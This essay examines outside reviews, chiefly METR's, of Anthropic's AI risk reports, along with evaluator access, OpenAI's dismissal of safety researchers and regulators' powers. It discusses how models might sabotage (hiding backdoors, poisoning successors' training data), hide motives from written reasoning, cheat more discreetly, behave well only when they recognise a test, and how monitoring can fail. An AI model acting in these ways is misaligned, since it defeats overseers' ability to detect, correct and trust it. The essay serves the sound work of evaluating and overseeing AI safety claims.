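American law distinguishes between an agency taking a private body's advice and giving that body the decision. The Federal Communications Commission runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, and a private company estimates how much money the fund will need. In 2025 opponents told the Supreme Court that this arrangement gave a public power to a private firm. The Court disagreed because the commission could revise the estimates and made the final decision. A regulator could likewise treat a developer's safety case as expert advice that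 it is free to reject. But if the regulator never rejected a safety case, it would be hard to tell whether it was still making the decision itself.

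## What outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports have found

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. Each time, it accepted the main conclusion that the risk was low, but often for reasons other than Anthropic's.

| Review | Anthropic's claim | What METR could see |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | The full report, an internal review of it, some test data, and staff's answers to questions |
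| March 2026 | The risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low | The full report and other private material |
| May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Private material, some of it from the March review |
| October 2026 | The risk from misalignment in the models of July is low | The internal version of the report and nothing else |
| November 2026 | The risk from automated research by the models of July is low | A private version of the report and extensive internal data |

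### The first review

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described the exercise as practice for obligations Anthropic might have later. They defined sabotage as harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of its successors.

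Anthropic made three claims about Opus 4 that counted against all nine. Anthropic said the model was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic relied partly on being able to read it. But a model might learn to leave a bad motive out of its written reasoning without elaborate planning. If training penalises bad written reasoning, the model may stop writing such thoughts but still act on them.

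METR therefore asked how much of this pressure Anthropic had applied. Anthropic first answered that the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who accepted it would have put too much trust in the model's written reasoning.

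METR had a similar doubt about cheating. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against the cheating it caught, which could have taught the model either to stop or to cheat more discreetly. Anthropic believed the model had stopped, because mentions of cheating in its written reasoning had fallen at the same rate as the cheating itself. METR wasn't convinced, because it isn't obvious what rates to expect from a model that is learning to hide its cheating.

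METR still agreed that the risk was low, citing Opus 4's limited abilities and its own experience with earlier models. It also tried to check whether Anthropic's answers were true by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had interviewed one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

### Evidence from outside the report

In March 2026, METR pointed to minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It also thought the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the assessment. METR based its confidence in the conclusion partly on the model's uneventful first weeks in public use.

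Those weeks after release provide better evidence about the model's abilities than about any hidden aims, since many people were trying to get as much out of it as they could and some would have publicised anything startling. But a regulator deciding before release wouldn't have had this evidence. Anthropic (2025) deliberately left most post-release evidence out of its pilot report so that the analysis could also cover later models. The March review suggests that the argument wasn't yet strong enough without that evidence.

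METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim about automated research. The claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options. Suppose all 16 had said that the model couldn't do the work, and that they were a random sample of staff. Even then, as many as 17% of all staff might have disagreed:

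0.83¹⁶ ≈ 5%

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. With 15 answers the limit would be 18%, so the mistake hardly weakens the evidence. It is more worrying because it suggests that nobody had checked the report carefully.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because it had since tested the model itself, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it.

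### The argument of August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 report runs to 186 pages. In the chapter on misalignment, Anthropic makes eight claims, which in plainer words are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere.
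4. The expected harm from severe, undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some situations is low.
5. If known misalignment or the situational kind threatened a catastrophe, something would probably prevent or limit it.
6. If undiscovered misalignment of the general kind threatened one, something would be "somewhat likely" to prevent or limit it.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
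8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

The third claim is important because Anthropic is less sure that it could contain a model whose hidden aims affect everything it does. Anthropic supports the claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Each of these alone leads Anthropic only to "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but it argues that together they justify "very unlikely".

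That works only if the four lines of evidence don't share a flaw. Suppose a regulator starts by giving hidden misalignment a 20% chance, which is odds of 0.25. Each line of evidence is four times as likely to look reassuring if the model is fine as if it is misaligned. If the four are independent:

0.25 ÷ 4⁴ ≈ 0.001, or a chance of about 0.1%

If they would all be wrong for the same reason, they count only once:

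0.25 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.06, or a chance of about 6%

A shared flaw is plausible, since earlier models may also have seemed well behaved because they recognised when someone was testing them. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the report's limitations.

When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this chapter in October, their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had already relied on limited ability in its first review. A conclusion that depends on limited ability has to be re-examined with each more capable model.

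Axios reports that Anthropic itself was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased system, called Model 2, than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

The November review again covered automated research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's wider investigation found AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration, a possibility it had criticised Anthropic for overlooking in May. METR still agreed that catastrophic risk was low, despite its doubts about the early warning threshold.

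### A regulator with only the document

Many of METR's objections did not depend on confidential evidence. In the pilot report, for example, Anthropic cited Opus 4's weakness against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, as a sign of limited ability. METR saw almost no connection between that weakness and the model's ability. Anyone who knew the subject could have made that objection, or objected that a survey of 16 people was too small.

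The public documents were much less useful for checking whether the conclusion was true despite the weak argument. In October 2025, METR needed redacted information to confirm that the pilot report's conclusions applied to Opus 4.1. In May, a regulator with only the report could have accepted a conclusion without adequate evidence, or rejected one that METR believed was correct. The sensible response would have been to ask for more evidence, but the regulator would have needed the power to obtain it.

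Redactions can also make a developer look better. METR thought the redactions in the pilot report were reasonable. But in October 2026, METR came to believe, from examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Some problems weren't in the private documents either. According to a cybersecurity blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that one of its classifiers (automated filters that block dangerous requests) had had a gap for eleven months. Reviewers can't learn from a report about a gap the developer hasn't found, so somebody has to test the filter.

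### Who controls the reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Neither has much financial influence over METR, which raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, depended on fees from the factories they audited. METR does depend on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes its conclusions could invite a different reviewer next time.

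For the first review, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the text before publication. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic was looking for leaks and wouldn't try to change the conclusions. Anthropic changed nothing. A year later, Anthropic had an explicit veto over the October review and didn't use it. Reviewers might soften their findings to avoid a veto, but METR's blunt criticism suggests that it did little of this.

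Anthropic and OpenAI also both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish from later reviews, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report recounted in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had some reason to worry, since attackers stole a METR key for using public AI models earlier in 2026 and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

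In September 2026 Anthropic committed itself to stronger outside assessment, and on 15 October it set out the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Other evaluators get less:

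| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but Anthropic can redact some details and the evaluator can publicly object |
| Third, so far only METR | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR's new terms are much better than a veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. But redactions can still hide important findings. In the November study, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. METR had far more access than in October, when it published without redactions, but readers had to take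 more of its reasoning on trust.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is only partly right, because bank inspectors work for a public authority and the bank can't remove them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it. That deals with the obvious conflicts of interest, but people who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to share the staff's assumptions.

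Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face, which would be a different kind of evaluator. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, so it had direct experience of what happens when a developer loses control of its tests.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property.

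KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the third researcher, Jasmine Wang, said OpenAI had fired her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

OpenAI described the matter as a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluation.

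OpenAI gave no further details publicly and METR declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Companies have to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but outside reviewers learn a lot from staff who answer their questions. The researchers warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues more afraid to speak. Staff could become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is accurate, particularly if they don't know what the three did wrong.

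Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. Two weeks later, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new weaknesses. The relationship had evidently survived for the moment, although the two testers may have done much of the work before the dismissals.

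### What the criticism changed

METR's first review had the clearest effect. An earlier draft listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new, because Anthropic had fixed many of the issues in the draft, partly by disclosing more about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR had also advised Anthropic to avoid putting pressure on models' written reasoning in training, and Anthropic suggested steps toward this for future models.

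In March and May, METR reviewed the original report and a revised version, and advised people to read its review of the original. Regulators could usefully copy this practice, because otherwise a developer can quietly correct its mistakes and nobody learns how good its first attempt was.

By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research and its redaction practices. These changes fit METR's criticisms, but Anthropic may have had other reasons. Preparing material for reviewers can also help a developer find its own mistakes. Anthropic discovered its fourth security incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

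Criticism has done less to fix the most serious weakness, which is harder to correct than a survey. Nobody yet knows how to be sure that a model isn't behaving well only because it recognises a test. METR warned in October 2025 that this awareness might be distorting Anthropic's alignment tests, and repeated the warning in March 2026. In October 2026, METR still didn't trust the company's methods to detect a higher risk.

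### What METR can't do

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered misalignment risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR can't require a developer to undergo a review, and a developer with something to hide is presumably the least likely to volunteer. In its own policy, Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews of its risk reports, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

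METR also cannot make a developer wait for its review. It tests some models before release, but all five reviews of Anthropic's reports came out when the models were already in use, at least inside the company. The November review appeared 113 days after the date of the models it covered. A public authority could require the review to be finished before a model is released or used more widely within the company.

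Failing a review has no formal consequences either. When METR found in May that the evidence was inadequate, Anthropic didn't have to withdraw its claim or restrict the model. A regulator could have set a deadline for better evidence and restricted the model if the company didn't provide it. The European Commission already has roughly these powers. A regulator could also punish false answers, whereas METR had to check Anthropic's answers by looking for volunteers to interview.

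Employees would also be safer talking to a regulator than to METR. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who warn the authorities about a serious danger, but it probably wouldn't protect them for what they tell METR, which is a private nonprofit.

Legal powers wouldn't provide better ways to measure the risk, however. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Developers don't yet make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and good results on an alignment test may only show that training taught the model to game the test. A regulator could require developers to make claims that evidence could contradict, but it would still depend on researchers to work out how to test the most important ones.
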